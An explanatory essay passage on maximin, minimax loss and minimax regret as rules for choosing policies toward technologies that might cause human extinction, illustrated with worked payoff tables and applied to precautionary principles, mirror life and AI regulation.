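# Maximin and minimax rules for governing technology that could cause human extinction

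## What the two rules say and when they disagree

Maximin and minimax are rules for choosing among options when the chooser does not know which of several possible circumstances will occur. Under maximin, the chooser takes the option whose worst possible result is best, and under minimax, the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. Neither rule requires the chooser to estimate how probable the circumstances are. The statistician Abraham Wald built a general theory of statistics around such a rule in the 1940s, and economists, engineers and philosophers later adopted it.

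This explains their appeal in debates over technologies that might cause human extinction. A government deciding how freely companies may develop advanced artificial intelligence, for example, has no record of past extinctions to show how often such ventures end badly, but it can still list what might happen and compare the worst cases. The two rules are sometimes equivalent, but they can lead to different policies depending on what one counts as a loss.

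### Options, states and payoffs

An option is a policy the chooser can adopt, such as a halt to a technology or a licensing scheme. A state is a way the world might be that the chooser does not control, such as the technology turning out safe or dangerous. The payoff u(a, s) is a number for how good the result is when option a meets state s, and higher numbers are better. If there are only a few options and states, the payoffs fit in a table with one row for each option and one column for each state.

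The chooser has to list the possible states before applying any rule. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, describes this as a list of "known unknowns". Decision theorists assume that the chooser can name every state that might occur, and their theory gives no guidance on possibilities that nobody has conceived. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, write that people who are surer than their evidence allows leave out states that could be real, while people who disregard credible evidence keep states they could have ruled out. Under a worst-case rule, one far-fetched catastrophe left on the list can determine the choice.

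One option dominates another if its payoff is at least as high in every state and higher in at least one. Manski notes a consensus among decision theorists that nobody should take a dominated option, so rejecting one requires no special rule. It is harder to choose among the remaining options, each of which does better than any given rival in some state and worse in another.

If the chooser had trustworthy probabilities for the states, the obvious choice would be the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of its payoffs weighted by the probability of each state. Casinos and insurers work this way. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for cases like theirs, where one can calculate the chances or estimate them from past frequencies, and used "uncertainty" for cases where one can do neither. John Maynard Keynes argued the same year that many probabilities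 have no numerical value. His later examples included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead.

Knight's second category is now called deep uncertainty, where people can list the outcomes but cannot give them reliable probabilities. Dominitz and Manski treat "ambiguity" and "Knightian uncertainty" as synonyms for it. Some theorists doubt that such situations exist. The statistician Leonard Savage held that an individual is never completely ignorant in this sense, because he always has some degree of belief about each state (Giocoli 2011, *From Wald to Savage*). Whether the dangers of AI fall into this category is a separate and partly empirical dispute.

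### Maximin and the game against Nature

Maximin picks the option whose lowest payoff is highest. In symbols, it picks the option a that solves

maxₐ minₛ u(a, s).

The inner part of the expression gives each option's lowest payoff over all the states, and the outer part selects the option for which that lowest payoff is highest. In *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, the mathematician Sniedovich works through a small case with three options and five scenarios.

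| Option | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Scenario 5 | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Second | 8 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 8 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Maximin picks the first option because its worst outcome, 4, is better than the worst outcome of any other option. It does so even though some other option would do better in four of the five scenarios. Raising the second option's 9 to 9,000 would not change the choice. The rule requires only a ranking of the outcomes, not a measure of how much better one is than another.

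Sniedovich traces the idea of minimising the largest error to Leonhard Euler and Johann Heinrich Lambert, who applied it to calculation and measurement in the eighteenth century, long before anyone proposed it as a rule for choice under uncertainty. Wald applied it to hypothesis testing, where a statistician must eventually accept or reject a hypothesis and mistakes cause losses. Giocoli writes that Wald proposed in a 1939 paper that a statistician who has no probabilities for the possible truths should choose the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest. By 1945 Wald had recognised that this problem has the form of a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, which John von Neumann had already analysed. The statistician plays against Nature, which picks the true state.

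The comparison has an obvious weakness, which Wald (1950) conceded in *Statistical Decision Functions*, because one can hardly say that Nature wants to harm the statistician. He thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did, since its choice is unknown, and he considered the rule reasonable for someone without probabilities. He offered little more in its defence. A theorem in the same book shows that, under fairly general conditions, the procedure with the smallest maximum loss is also the best on average for someone who holds the least favourable probabilities. A person who follows the rule therefore acts much like someone who has adopted those probabilities. The phrase "games against Nature" caught on quickly, and Milnor (1951) used it as the title of an axiomatic study of several competing rules for such games.

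### Why minimax loss is the same rule

Wald counted in losses, so his rule was to minimise a maximum. That changes nothing of substance. If the loss of an option in a state is simply its payoff with the sign reversed, then

minₐ maxₛ [−u(a, s)] = −maxₐ minₛ u(a, s),

and the same option solves both problems. An investor who lists returns and an investor who lists the same returns as negative losses will buy the same thing. Sniedovich accordingly treats the two forms as one rule, with maximin the version for outcomes where larger is better and minimax the version for outcomes where smaller is better.

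Maximin and minimax also agree when losses are measured from a fixed point other than zero. Suppose the best possible result is 100, and define loss as the shortfall from 100. Every loss then rises by 100, so the ranking of the options stays the same. The two rules can disagree if loss is measured from a point that changes from state to state, or if harms are recorded separately from benefits.

### Loss as regret

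According to Giocoli, Savage called the rule ultra-pessimistic when loss means negative payoff, and in his review of Wald's 1950 book he replaced that definition of loss with another. Savage (1972) sets out the new definition in full in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. An option's loss in a given state is the difference between the best payoff available in that state and the option's own payoff.

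Most writers now call this gap regret. Savage disliked the word because he found it "charged with emotion" and worried it would lead readers to think that the chooser always finds out what he has missed. In the technical sense, regret is the result of a subtraction, so it has a value even if humanity goes extinct and nobody is left to feel it.

Let M(s) be the highest payoff that any available option gives in state s. The regret of option a in state s is M(s) − u(a, s), and minimax regret picks the option that solves

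minₐ maxₛ [M(s) − u(a, s)].

In the small case above, the best payoffs in the five scenarios are 8, 9, 7, 7 and 9. The first option, which maximin picks, falls 5 short of the best in scenario 2. The second falls 7 short in scenario 5. The third is never more than 4 short, so minimax regret picks it. Unlike maximin, minimax regret requires the sizes of the gaps between payoffs, not just a ranking of outcomes. It also makes an option's score depend on which other options are available, which critics of the rule object to.

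In Savage's example, a man about to climb a ladder realizes it may be defective. Replacing it will cost him 1 unit, whatever its condition. Using it will gain him 1 unit if it is sound and lose him 10 through injury if it is not. Under maximin, he buys a new ladder, which seems sensible so far. Now suppose he can test the old ladder first for free.

Suppose that the test gives the right answer 95 times in 100, and that he plans to climb only if the ladder passes. If the ladder is sound, his average payoff under this plan is 0.90. If it is defective, his average is −1.45, because a bad ladder sometimes passes. That is worse than the −1 he can guarantee by throwing the ladder away untested, so maximin still picks the new ladder, and would do so unless the test were perfect. Savage thought this was clearly absurd. Under minimax regret, he should follow the test, because the plan's regret is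 0.10 if the ladder is sound and 0.45 if it is defective, while throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2.

The ladder is a strong argument against applying maximin in statistics, where the aim is to learn from observations. It is weaker where no good test exists. If the only way to test whether a technology can end humanity is to build it, following maximin wastes no easily obtained evidence.

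The two rules must agree if the best attainable payoff is the same in every state. M(s) is then a fixed number and regret is that number minus the payoff, so minimising the largest regret is the same as maximising the lowest payoff. Wald thought that in a typical problem the right decision brings no loss, whatever the state, so the best payoff is always zero. For that reason, Savage thought the regret version was Wald's own idea until Wald told him it was not. Hypothesis testing often meets the condition of equal best payoffs, but governing a technology that could cause extinction does not, because the best attainable payoff is far higher if the technology is safe than if it is dangerous.

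Manski gives a general case that shows how the rules differ. A planner must give everyone treatment A or everyone treatment B. The evidence shows only that each treatment's average benefit lies within a certain range, and any combination of values within the two ranges is possible. Maximin picks the treatment whose range has the higher lower end. Minimax regret picks A if the top of B's range minus the bottom of A's is less than the top of A's range minus the bottom of B's, which is equivalent to A's range having the higher midpoint. Suppose A's benefit lies between 40 and 50 and B's lies between 30 and 90. Maximin picks A because 40 is higher than 30, but minimax regret picks B because the midpoint of its range is 60, compared with 45 for A.

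If the planner can divide the population, the rules differ even more. Maximin still gives everyone A. By Manski's formula, minimax regret gives B to five people in seven and A to the other two, which reduces the largest possible regret from 20 to about 14. Dividing people between treatments limits the damage from choosing the wrong one. This helps less against extinction, because the risk can't be confined to part of the population.

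### Benefits and harms in separate accounts

The rules can also disagree when regret isn't involved. One official may consider only benefits and choose the option with the largest guaranteed benefit, while another considers only harms and chooses the option whose worst possible harm is smallest. The example below has two options and two states.

| Option | Benefit in state 1 | Harm in state 1 | Benefit in state 2 | Harm in state 2 |
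|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 12 | 10 |

The official who applies maximin to the benefits picks A, because A guarantees a benefit of 30 and B only 5. The official who applies minimax to the harms picks B, because B's harm is at most 10 and A's could reach 50.

The disagreement disappears when we subtract the harms from the benefits. A is then worth 30 in state 1 and 10 in state 2, while B is worth 5 and 2. Maximin picks A, and no sensible rule would pick B, because A dominates it. An official who minimises harm alone would choose B and leave people worse off in both states.

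That verdict stands only if a unit of benefit cancels a unit of harm. Where the benefit is money and the harm is death, or the two fall on different people, anyone who subtracts one from the other must first justify how much benefit offsets a given harm. Wald touched on this difficulty when he discussed tests in which one kind of mistake may cause deaths and the others only lose money. His framework lets the statistician limit the probability of some kinds of mistake and then choose among the procedures that meet the limit. This limit is a compromise between counting harms and benefits separately and combining them. Preventing the graver harm takes priority until the limit is met, and benefits then decide among the remaining procedures.

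Extinction is awkward to count when harms and benefits are tallied separately, because it harms the people who die and also cancels every benefit that would have come later. The examples that follow give each outcome a single net payoff, with the harms already subtracted.

### What writers mean by "minimax"

Writers use the names of these rules inconsistently. Wald called his rule minimax because he worked with losses, but Sniedovich calls the same rule Wald's maximin. When discussing games, Wald uses "minimax strategy" for both players' strategies, including that of the player who maximises his own smallest gain. Savage uses "the minimax rule" for what is now called minimax regret, and "loss" for what is now called regret. Manski warns that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two lead to the same choice only in special cases. Readers who see "minimax" alone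 in a paper on technology policy therefore have to check what the author is minimising.

From here on, maximin means the rule that picks the option whose worst possible payoff is highest. Minimax loss picks the option whose largest possible loss is smallest, and it is the same rule as maximin when loss is the payoff with its sign reversed. The rule based on regret is always called by its full name, minimax regret.

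### Halt, Licensing and Open development

Suppose a government is choosing among three policies for a new technology. Under Halt, nobody may develop it. Under Licensing, developers may proceed if they meet safety conditions, which slow them down. Under Open development, anyone may proceed. The technology is either safe or dangerous, and the government cannot tell which. Payoffs range from 0 for human extinction to 100 for the full benefit of the technology.

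| Option | Payoff if safe | Payoff if dangerous | Lowest payoff | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Licensing | 80 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Open development | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The numbers are hypothetical and serve only to show how the rules work. The 40 for Halt represents a world without the technology, which is much the same whether the technology is safe or dangerous. Licensing secures most of the benefit if the technology is safe. If it is dangerous, the safety conditions prevent extinction, but the payoff is 30 because people suffer accidents that a halt would have prevented. No option dominates another.

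Maximin picks Halt, because its lowest payoff, 40, is the highest of the three. Regret is the gap between an option's payoff and the best payoff in the same state, which is 100 from Open development if the technology is safe and 40 from Halt if it is dangerous. The largest regret is 60 for Halt, 20 for Licensing and 40 for Open development, so minimax regret picks Licensing.

Of the other two options, Halt has a larger maximum regret than Open development, even though only Open development can end in extinction. If the technology is dangerous, the best available result is 40, so extinction counts as a shortfall of 40. If it is safe, the best available result is 100, so a needless halt counts as a shortfall of 60. Someone who finds it outrageous that a missed opportunity should outweigh human extinction can reject regret as the measure, or can keep it and change the scale, which values a world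 without the technology at only 40 more than extinction.

Changing the payoffs can switch minimax regret's choice from Licensing to either Halt or Open development, while maximin picks Halt in all the cases described here. Someone who thinks people can live very well without the technology might raise Halt's payoff in both states. Minimax regret still picks Licensing until Halt's payoff reaches 65, and picks Halt above that. Someone who thinks the technology would bring more wealth than we can now imagine might instead leave Halt at 40 and multiply the payoffs of Licensing and Open development in the safe state. Once those payoffs have more than doubled, the benefit that Licensing forgoes exceeds 40, and minimax regret picks Open development.

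Statisticians often choose among procedures at random. A government could do the same, and choosing Licensing with 80% probability and Open development with 20% would lower its largest expected regret from 20 to 16. Drawing lots over a policy that might kill everyone would be hard to defend, so the comparisons below leave lotteries out.

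## The case for choosing the best worst case

In the example of Halt, Licensing and Open development, maximin picks Halt however much good a safe technology would do. Few of the rule's defenders would use it for every choice. The political philosopher John Rawls, who gave maximin its best-known defence in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances. People who want to apply it to dangerous technology mostly argue that this is the kind of case Rawls had in mind.

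### Rawls's three conditions

Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose for their society if they did not know their own position in it. He argued that they would compare societies by the position of the worst-off person, as maximin requires. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes the three conditions that Rawls thought made this rule reasonable. The chooser has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes, he cares very little, if at all, about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the options he rejects have outcomes that one can hardly accept. Rawls thought the case for the rule was clearest when all three conditions hold to the highest degree.

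He illustrated the rule with a small table of gains and losses.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 |
| Second | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 |
| Third | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

Maximin picks the third option. This makes sense if 5 is enough for a decent life and the chooser hardly cares about having more, though it looks overcautious to anyone who wants a chance of 14. If 5, 8 and 14 are worth nearly the same to the chooser, the third option is about as good as its rivals in states 2 and 3 and far better in state 1, so it comes close to dominating them.

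If he did not care at all about gains above 5, he would pick the third option even if he knew the probabilities. If he cares a little, he might gamble if the probability of state 1 were low enough. Without reliable probabilities, he has no good reason to think the gamble is worth it.

### Gardiner's core precautionary principle

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied this argument to environmental policy in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). A precautionary principle calls for protection against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm likely. Critics complain that such principles either forbid almost everything or require nothing, and some argue that they contradict basic conditions of rational choice. Gardiner's version requires precautions against the worst case only where Rawls's three conditions hold.

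Gardiner asks the reader to choose between two options. Under option A, someone either gives you $100 or shoots you. Under option B, someone either gives you $50 or slaps you on the wrist. B is the maximin choice. Sunstein points out that A might be better if the chance of getting the $100 were 99.99999%, but the reader in Gardiner's example doesn't know the odds. Gardiner calls it foolhardy to risk death for an extra $50 in that situation.

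Gardiner adds a fourth condition, that the threat must be realistic, which excludes far-fetched catastrophes from the possible states. The philosopher Henry Shue calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement", and Hopster (2021) writes in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* that everyone who works on precaution accepts some version of it. But the condition is hard to state without contradiction, because someone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic seems to be giving it a very low probability, and the principle applies only where reliable probabilities are missing. On Sunstein's reading, we can sometimes know that a threat's probability is trivial even when we can't assign probabilities to the threats that remain.

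Hopster responds by applying the test of realism before considering how bad the harm would be. Once a threat passes the test, a graver harm needs less evidence to justify precautions. Fears that 5G phone networks will ruin people's health fail the test because they have no credible scientific basis, so the size of the feared harm isn't considered. This order matters for extinction because the harm is so large that, without the test, any story about it would justify precautions. A threat can count as realistic on the basis of a scientific argument that known mechanisms could produce the harm, even if nobody can say how probable it is.

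People also disagree about what it means to care little for further gains. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example in which one option yields 7 or 6, depending on the state of the world, and the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. That seems excessive unless something important, such as survival, depends on getting at least 6. The same article presents Jonathan Aldred's reading of the condition, that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. On that view, a person could want the gains very much and still refuse to risk such an outcome. This would extend maximin to cases where precautions are expensive, but it conflicts with the way people accept small risks of death for ordinary benefits.

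Gardiner thought climate change met the conditions. The climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein rejects the last claim, arguing that a country that did everything it could to rule out the worst case would suffer unemployment and poverty.

Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, object to borrowing Rawls's argument. Rawls was describing a thought experiment, so he could stipulate one chooser, two well-defined options and an acceptable worst case under one of them. Real governments face opposition at home and competitors abroad, and nobody knows in enough detail how a decarbonised world energy system would work. Precautions may also carry catastrophic risks. Defenders of the principle therefore have to show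 that an affordable and safe option exists, though the objection does not refute the principle itself.

### What avoiding the worst case costs

The social theorist Jon Elster defended maximin in *Explaining Technical Change* (1983), using nuclear power as his example. He argued that under uncertainty it is rational to act as if the worst will happen, provided that the options have equally good best cases. Even someone who strongly wants large gains can then choose the safer option, because its best case is just as good.

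Sunstein accepts the logic but thinks the example is less convincing now. Elster wrote that sun, wind and water were too doubtful to be more than "interesting side options", and Sunstein asks what implicit probability judgement lay behind that sentence. Even a rule that doesn't use probabilities depends on someone's view of which alternatives could work.

Sunstein's own position has shifted a little. Sunstein's 2019 draft of *Maximin* called the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, while the published article, *Maximin* (2020), says only that it is not a good one. Both versions list four conditions under which it becomes attractive:

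- The worst case is very bad and not improbable.
- The worst case is highly improbable, but so bad that avoiding it is still worthwhile in terms of expected value.
- Regulators face deep uncertainty.
- The probability distribution may have a "fat tail", meaning that very bad outcomes are more probable than usual.

In the first two cases, an official who weighs costs and benefits by probability would reach the same decision without maximin. Saying that a risk has fat tails is also a claim about probability. Only deep uncertainty gives maximin a separate justification. Even then, Sunstein warns against precautions that cost a great deal or rule out a "miracle", his term for an extraordinarily good outcome of low or unknown probability.

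By 2024 Sunstein had reduced the matter to how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and what the chooser loses by avoiding it. Suppose one option could turn out as well as 10 or as badly as −5, and another as well as 15 or as badly as −6. Maximin picks the first. Sunstein's choice would depend on what the numbers stand for. If the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, maximin is attractive. If it is a minor nuisance and 15 is much better than 10, the second option may be the better choice.

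Sunstein also imagines a technology that could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million. Its worst case is worse than that of a ban, so a regulator following maximin would ban it. Sunstein thinks a regulator could reasonably decide that $10 million does not matter much and allow the technology. When two options have similar worst cases and one has a far better best case, he would choose that one.

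This version of maximin is easier to defend, but a ranking of outcomes is no longer enough to apply it. Answering Sunstein's questions requires at least a rough idea of how much better one outcome is than another, which he thinks regulators often have even when they have no probabilities. The amount the chooser gives up is also close to what minimax regret measures.

### A flight to Chicago

The economist Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, gives the most famous counterexample to maximin. A New Yorker is offered a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago, but to take the Chicago job he has to fly there the next day. The worst outcome if he chooses New York is having a poor job, while the worst outcome if he chooses Chicago is dying in a plane crash. Maximin therefore picks New York, however unlikely a crash is and however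 much he wants the better job. By the same reasoning, Harsanyi writes, nobody could ever cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

Harsanyi thought it irrational to let a possible disaster determine everything one does, however unlikely it is. Other economists similarly objected that only people with infinite risk aversion would choose maximin. The economist Richard Musgrave thought that even with high stakes, people might well accept a lower guaranteed minimum for a chance of larger gains.

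The flight example is a decisive objection to following maximin everywhere, but a weak one to the qualified rule. Air travel has a long safety record, so the traveller has reliable probabilities, and he cares a great deal about the better job. Two of Rawls's conditions therefore fail, and a follower of Rawls could tell him to fly. Sunstein adds that the charge of infinite risk aversion assumes the chooser is ignoring known probabilities, but under deep uncertainty there are none to ignore. He concedes that the charge is stronger when the uncertainty is bounded. If regulators knew that the chance of disaster was between 0.02% and 0.05%, an unqualified maximin rule would still require them to eliminate it, whatever the cost.

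Harsanyi's second argument is harder to answer. He agreed with Rawls that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only where weighing outcomes by probability would lead to the same decision or one almost as good. Where the two decisions differ substantially, he thought maximin led to the unreasonable one. Rawls's table partly supports him, since the third option is best under almost any probabilities if gains above 5 hardly matter.

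A defender of maximin can resist the argument only by holding that people must make some choices without usable probabilities. Harsanyi sided with Savage, who denied this. Sunstein replies that one can infer degrees of belief even from the choices of his two Labradors, but that this does not make the numbers reliable. Elster gives the example of a political scientist pressed to estimate the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. He could give a number, but nobody would act on it.

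Rawls answered some of Harsanyi's other examples by saying that maximin was for large-scale questions about how to organise society. One of those examples was a doctor with enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. Harsanyi replied that governments face the same choice when they allocate medical care to hundreds of thousands of people, and asked at what number the moral rules were supposed to change. He seems right, because a policy that affects everyone can fail Rawls's conditions just as easily as one person's choice of job.

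Some philosophers would justify precaution without appealing to missing probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) bases it on risk-avoidance, the idea that people should give worse scenarios more weight even when they know the probabilities. This can justify emphasizing the worst case without ignoring the others.

### Trivial advice and too many hazards

The opposite complaint about the qualified rule is that it is trivial. If a society could remove an unknown danger of catastrophe by paying $1, it would obviously pay, and it wouldn't need a principle to decide. Sunstein thinks real disputes are rarely like this, because the precautions cost a lot. On this view, the rule is supported only in cases where the right choice is already obvious.

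But people often disagree about whether the conditions hold. Gardiner says this of climate change, where the argument is largely about which outcomes are unacceptable. Rawls's conditions also explain why missing probabilities don't justify waiting when precautions require little sacrifice, though some people argue that they do.

Sunstein's last objection is that a society following maximin could make itself poor by guarding against catastrophes that were never going to occur. Such a society might face 20 possible catastrophes whose probabilities it cannot estimate, and 20 hazards that are bad or extremely bad but not catastrophic, with known probabilities of up to 90%. It can eliminate any of them, at a high price. It would spend on the catastrophes first, and after eliminating one it might have no money left for a hazard that is almost certain to occur.

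Gardiner's test of realism would shorten the list of catastrophes. His conditions also help with those that remain, but only if the society applies them to its whole budget. It might be able to afford any one precaution but be ruined by paying for all 20, and the forgone gains would then no longer be small.

Maximin doesn't help the society decide which threats to remove first, either. If it can afford to remove only 5 of 20 extinction threats, its worst case is extinction whichever 5 it chooses. Sunstein finds some indirect support for a compromise in experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, who asked people to choose principles for distributing income and other goods. Most people rejected both maximin and maximizing the average, preferring to guarantee everyone a decent minimum and then make the average as high as possible.

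### Mirror life

At least one proposed technology, mirror life, may meet all of Rawls's conditions. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life builds its DNA and proteins from the same set of forms. A mirror organism would be made entirely from the opposite set. Nobody has created one, though some researchers had begun early work towards it.

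In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They argued that mirror bacteria would probably evade many of the immune defences of humans, animals and plants, and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of them had been sceptical of the danger at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves one day. They estimated that scientists would not be able to do so for at least ten years.

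They gave no probability of catastrophe and called their analysis necessarily uncertain. British science advisers have since noted that the bacteria's mirror-image structure might also make it harder for them to infect ordinary cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"). The worst case is plainly unacceptable, and the threat still seems realistic by Gardiner's test because it follows from what biologists know about immune systems and does not depend on a fanciful chain of events.

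The world would give up little by forgoing mirror bacteria, which makes this case unusual. Individual mirror-image molecules could be valuable as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without creating a living mirror organism. Adamala and colleagues therefore recommend that nobody create mirror organisms, that funders refuse to support attempts to do so, and that research on the useful molecules continue without new restrictions. Elster's condition nearly holds as well, since the best case without mirror bacteria is almost as good as the best case with them.

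An expected-value calculation would very likely lead to the same recommendation, so mirror life is no evidence that maximin is better than weighing probabilities. But the scientists could make a firm recommendation without first agreeing on the probability of disaster, which they had no safe way of finding out by experiment. In July 2026 the research organisation RAND published a strategy to prevent anyone in the world from creating mirror life. RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) argues that governments cannot wait and manage the harms as they appear, because containment may be impossible once a viable organism exists. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* reports that the strategy calls for the United States to work openly with other scientific powers, especially China, because secrecy would make rivals suspicious.

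So far, restraint on mirror life has depended mainly on scientists. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* reported in May 2026 that their voluntary moratorium was holding. In March, the UN Scientific Advisory Board had called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* in July that governments had not yet set out any policy response. In October, The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* was still calling for global rules and screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders.

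### Whether AI meets the conditions

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) uses maximin to argue for regulating AI. Some critics thought governments should not act on catastrophic risks that nobody can quantify, but Tokson replies that regulators have long done so, for example with pandemics and climate change. He writes that when a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, policymakers can choose the policy with the best worst case. He considers AI a prime example, partly because many experts think there is a substantial probability that it will cause human extinction, although others dispute those estimates. He concludes that meaningful regulation is better than leaving developers alone or waiting to see what happens.

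Tokson supported SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. He had also co-written a longer article on the subject with Arbel and Lin, *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to a summary on Arbel's website, the article favours licensing and advance review.

Maximin may not support these policies. Tokson writes that regulation is justified if it reduces a catastrophic risk, but maximin does not depend on how likely the worst case is. A law that halves the chance of extinction without removing it has the same worst case as no law. The problem is greater if no available policy can exclude extinction. If licensing prevents extinction, as in the example of the three policies, maximin ranks it above open development, but it then ranks a halt above licensing for the same reason. Tokson's argument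 works better as a case for giving catastrophe extra weight than as an application of maximin.

AI is least likely to meet the condition that the forgone gains be small. Tokson himself allows that regulation might be unjustified if the uncertain benefits it impedes are likely to outweigh the uncertain harms. Sunstein expects that eliminating the worst cases of AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. How much we would lose depends on the policy. With basic safety tests, we may lose very little compared with what a catastrophe would destroy, but the tests may not rule one out. A permanent halt would be much more likely to rule one out, but we would also lose the most. In the example, Halt sacrifices 60 of a possible 100 if the technology is safe.

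Someone who already lives comfortably might say that 40 is enough, and Rawls's chooser could say so because he was choosing for himself. But a government chooses for everyone, including people with diseases that AI might help to cure, who have good reason to care about the other 60. Defenders of a halt could appeal to Aldred's view that no gain outweighs extinction, or argue for a pause that only postpones the benefits.

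The Mint article attributes the mirror-life scientists' success to five conditions. Researchers agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, the field was small enough to coordinate, its pioneers were willing to abandon their own work, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability, and no state had staked its competitive position on developing it first. By contrast, companies and governments have invested heavily in advanced AI because they expect a great deal from it. Their expectations may be wrong, and what investors hope to earn is not the same as what everyone else would lose by going without AI. Still, it is hard to argue that society cares little for the gains when so many people are paying to obtain them.

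## The case for keeping the largest regret small

Maximin is hardest to defend when ruling out the worst case means giving up a great deal, as a long halt to advanced AI might. Minimax regret counts that loss, so it ranks Licensing above Halt in the example. But adding an option that nobody would choose can change the rule's recommendation, and how low extinction is scored affects the result in some cases but not in others.

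### Two ways of getting it wrong

A government can err by permitting a dangerous technology or by forbidding a safe one. Maximin takes the second error into account only if it leads to the worst possible outcome, which it rarely does. Savage objected to this pessimism and proposed minimax regret instead. Dominitz and Manski find his rule appealing because it limits how far the chosen option can fall short of the best one, whatever the true state of the world.

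Medical trials show the problem with treating the two mistakes differently. Researchers comparing a new treatment with the usual one conventionally accept a 5% chance of adopting the new one when it is no better, and a 10% to 20% chance of rejecting it when it is better. Manski objects that nothing in the theory of testing justifies these percentages, and that they don't account for how much each mistake harms patients. When there are two treatments, regret is the probability of choosing the wrong one multiplied by the harm of doing so. A drug regulator who used regret would count the patients who die waiting for a cure as well as those an unsafe drug kills.

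Public debate often considers the harm a policy would prevent or the cost of the policy, but not both. *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty* (Manski 2026) compares two American reports from 2025. One, by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, described the harm that greenhouse gases do but did not discuss the cost of cutting emissions. The other, by five scientists whom the Department of Energy had commissioned, considered the costs but portrayed mainstream research as exaggerating the harm. Calculating regret requires estimates of both, but so does calculating expected value, so this is more an argument against one-sided analysis than for minimax regret.

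Minimax regret has a more distinctive advantage when people disagree about the facts. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) suggest in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* that the rule can help people with incompatible views settle on a policy. In the example, someone convinced that the technology is safe thinks Halt falls 60 short of the best policy and Licensing 20 short. Someone convinced that it is dangerous thinks Open development falls 40 short and Licensing only 10. Licensing keeps the larger of their two shortfalls as small as possible, and neither person has to accept the other's probabilities. They do have to agree on a scale of payoffs, which may be just as hard when one outcome is extinction.

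Regret can also separate options that maximin can't. Guggenberger and Huang (2024), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, point out that maximin is often uninformative when a policymaker uses data to choose between treatments, because every policy has the same worst case. Regret still distinguishes between the policies if some would do better than others in less terrible states.

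Under minimax regret, as under maximin, one improbable state can determine the choice. That state can be a far-fetched utopia as easily as a far-fetched catastrophe, because regret includes missed benefits.

### How bad extinction has to be

Many people would say the example understates how bad extinction is. Suppose we lower extinction's score from 0 to −L, where L is any positive number, and leave the other payoffs alone.

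If Licensing reliably prevents extinction, the change doesn't affect which policy minimax regret picks. Open development's largest regret rises from 40 to 40 + L, but Licensing's stays at 20 and Halt's at 60, so the rule picks Licensing even if L is a billion. This choice is reasonable as long as the safety conditions are certain to work, because then extinction can't happen under Licensing.

Now suppose that they might fail. We can represent this by dividing the dangerous state in two.

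| Option | Payoff if safe | Payoff if dangerous and the safety conditions work | Payoff if dangerous and they fail | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Licensing | 80 | 30 | −L | 40 + L |
| Open development | 100 | −L | −L | 40 + L |

If L is below 20, Licensing and Open development tie, and both have a smaller largest regret than Halt. If L is above 20, the rule picks Halt. When L is exactly 20, extinction is 60 worse than a world without the technology, and the full benefit is 60 better. The rule therefore picks Halt when the loss from extinction would be larger than the gain from the full benefit.

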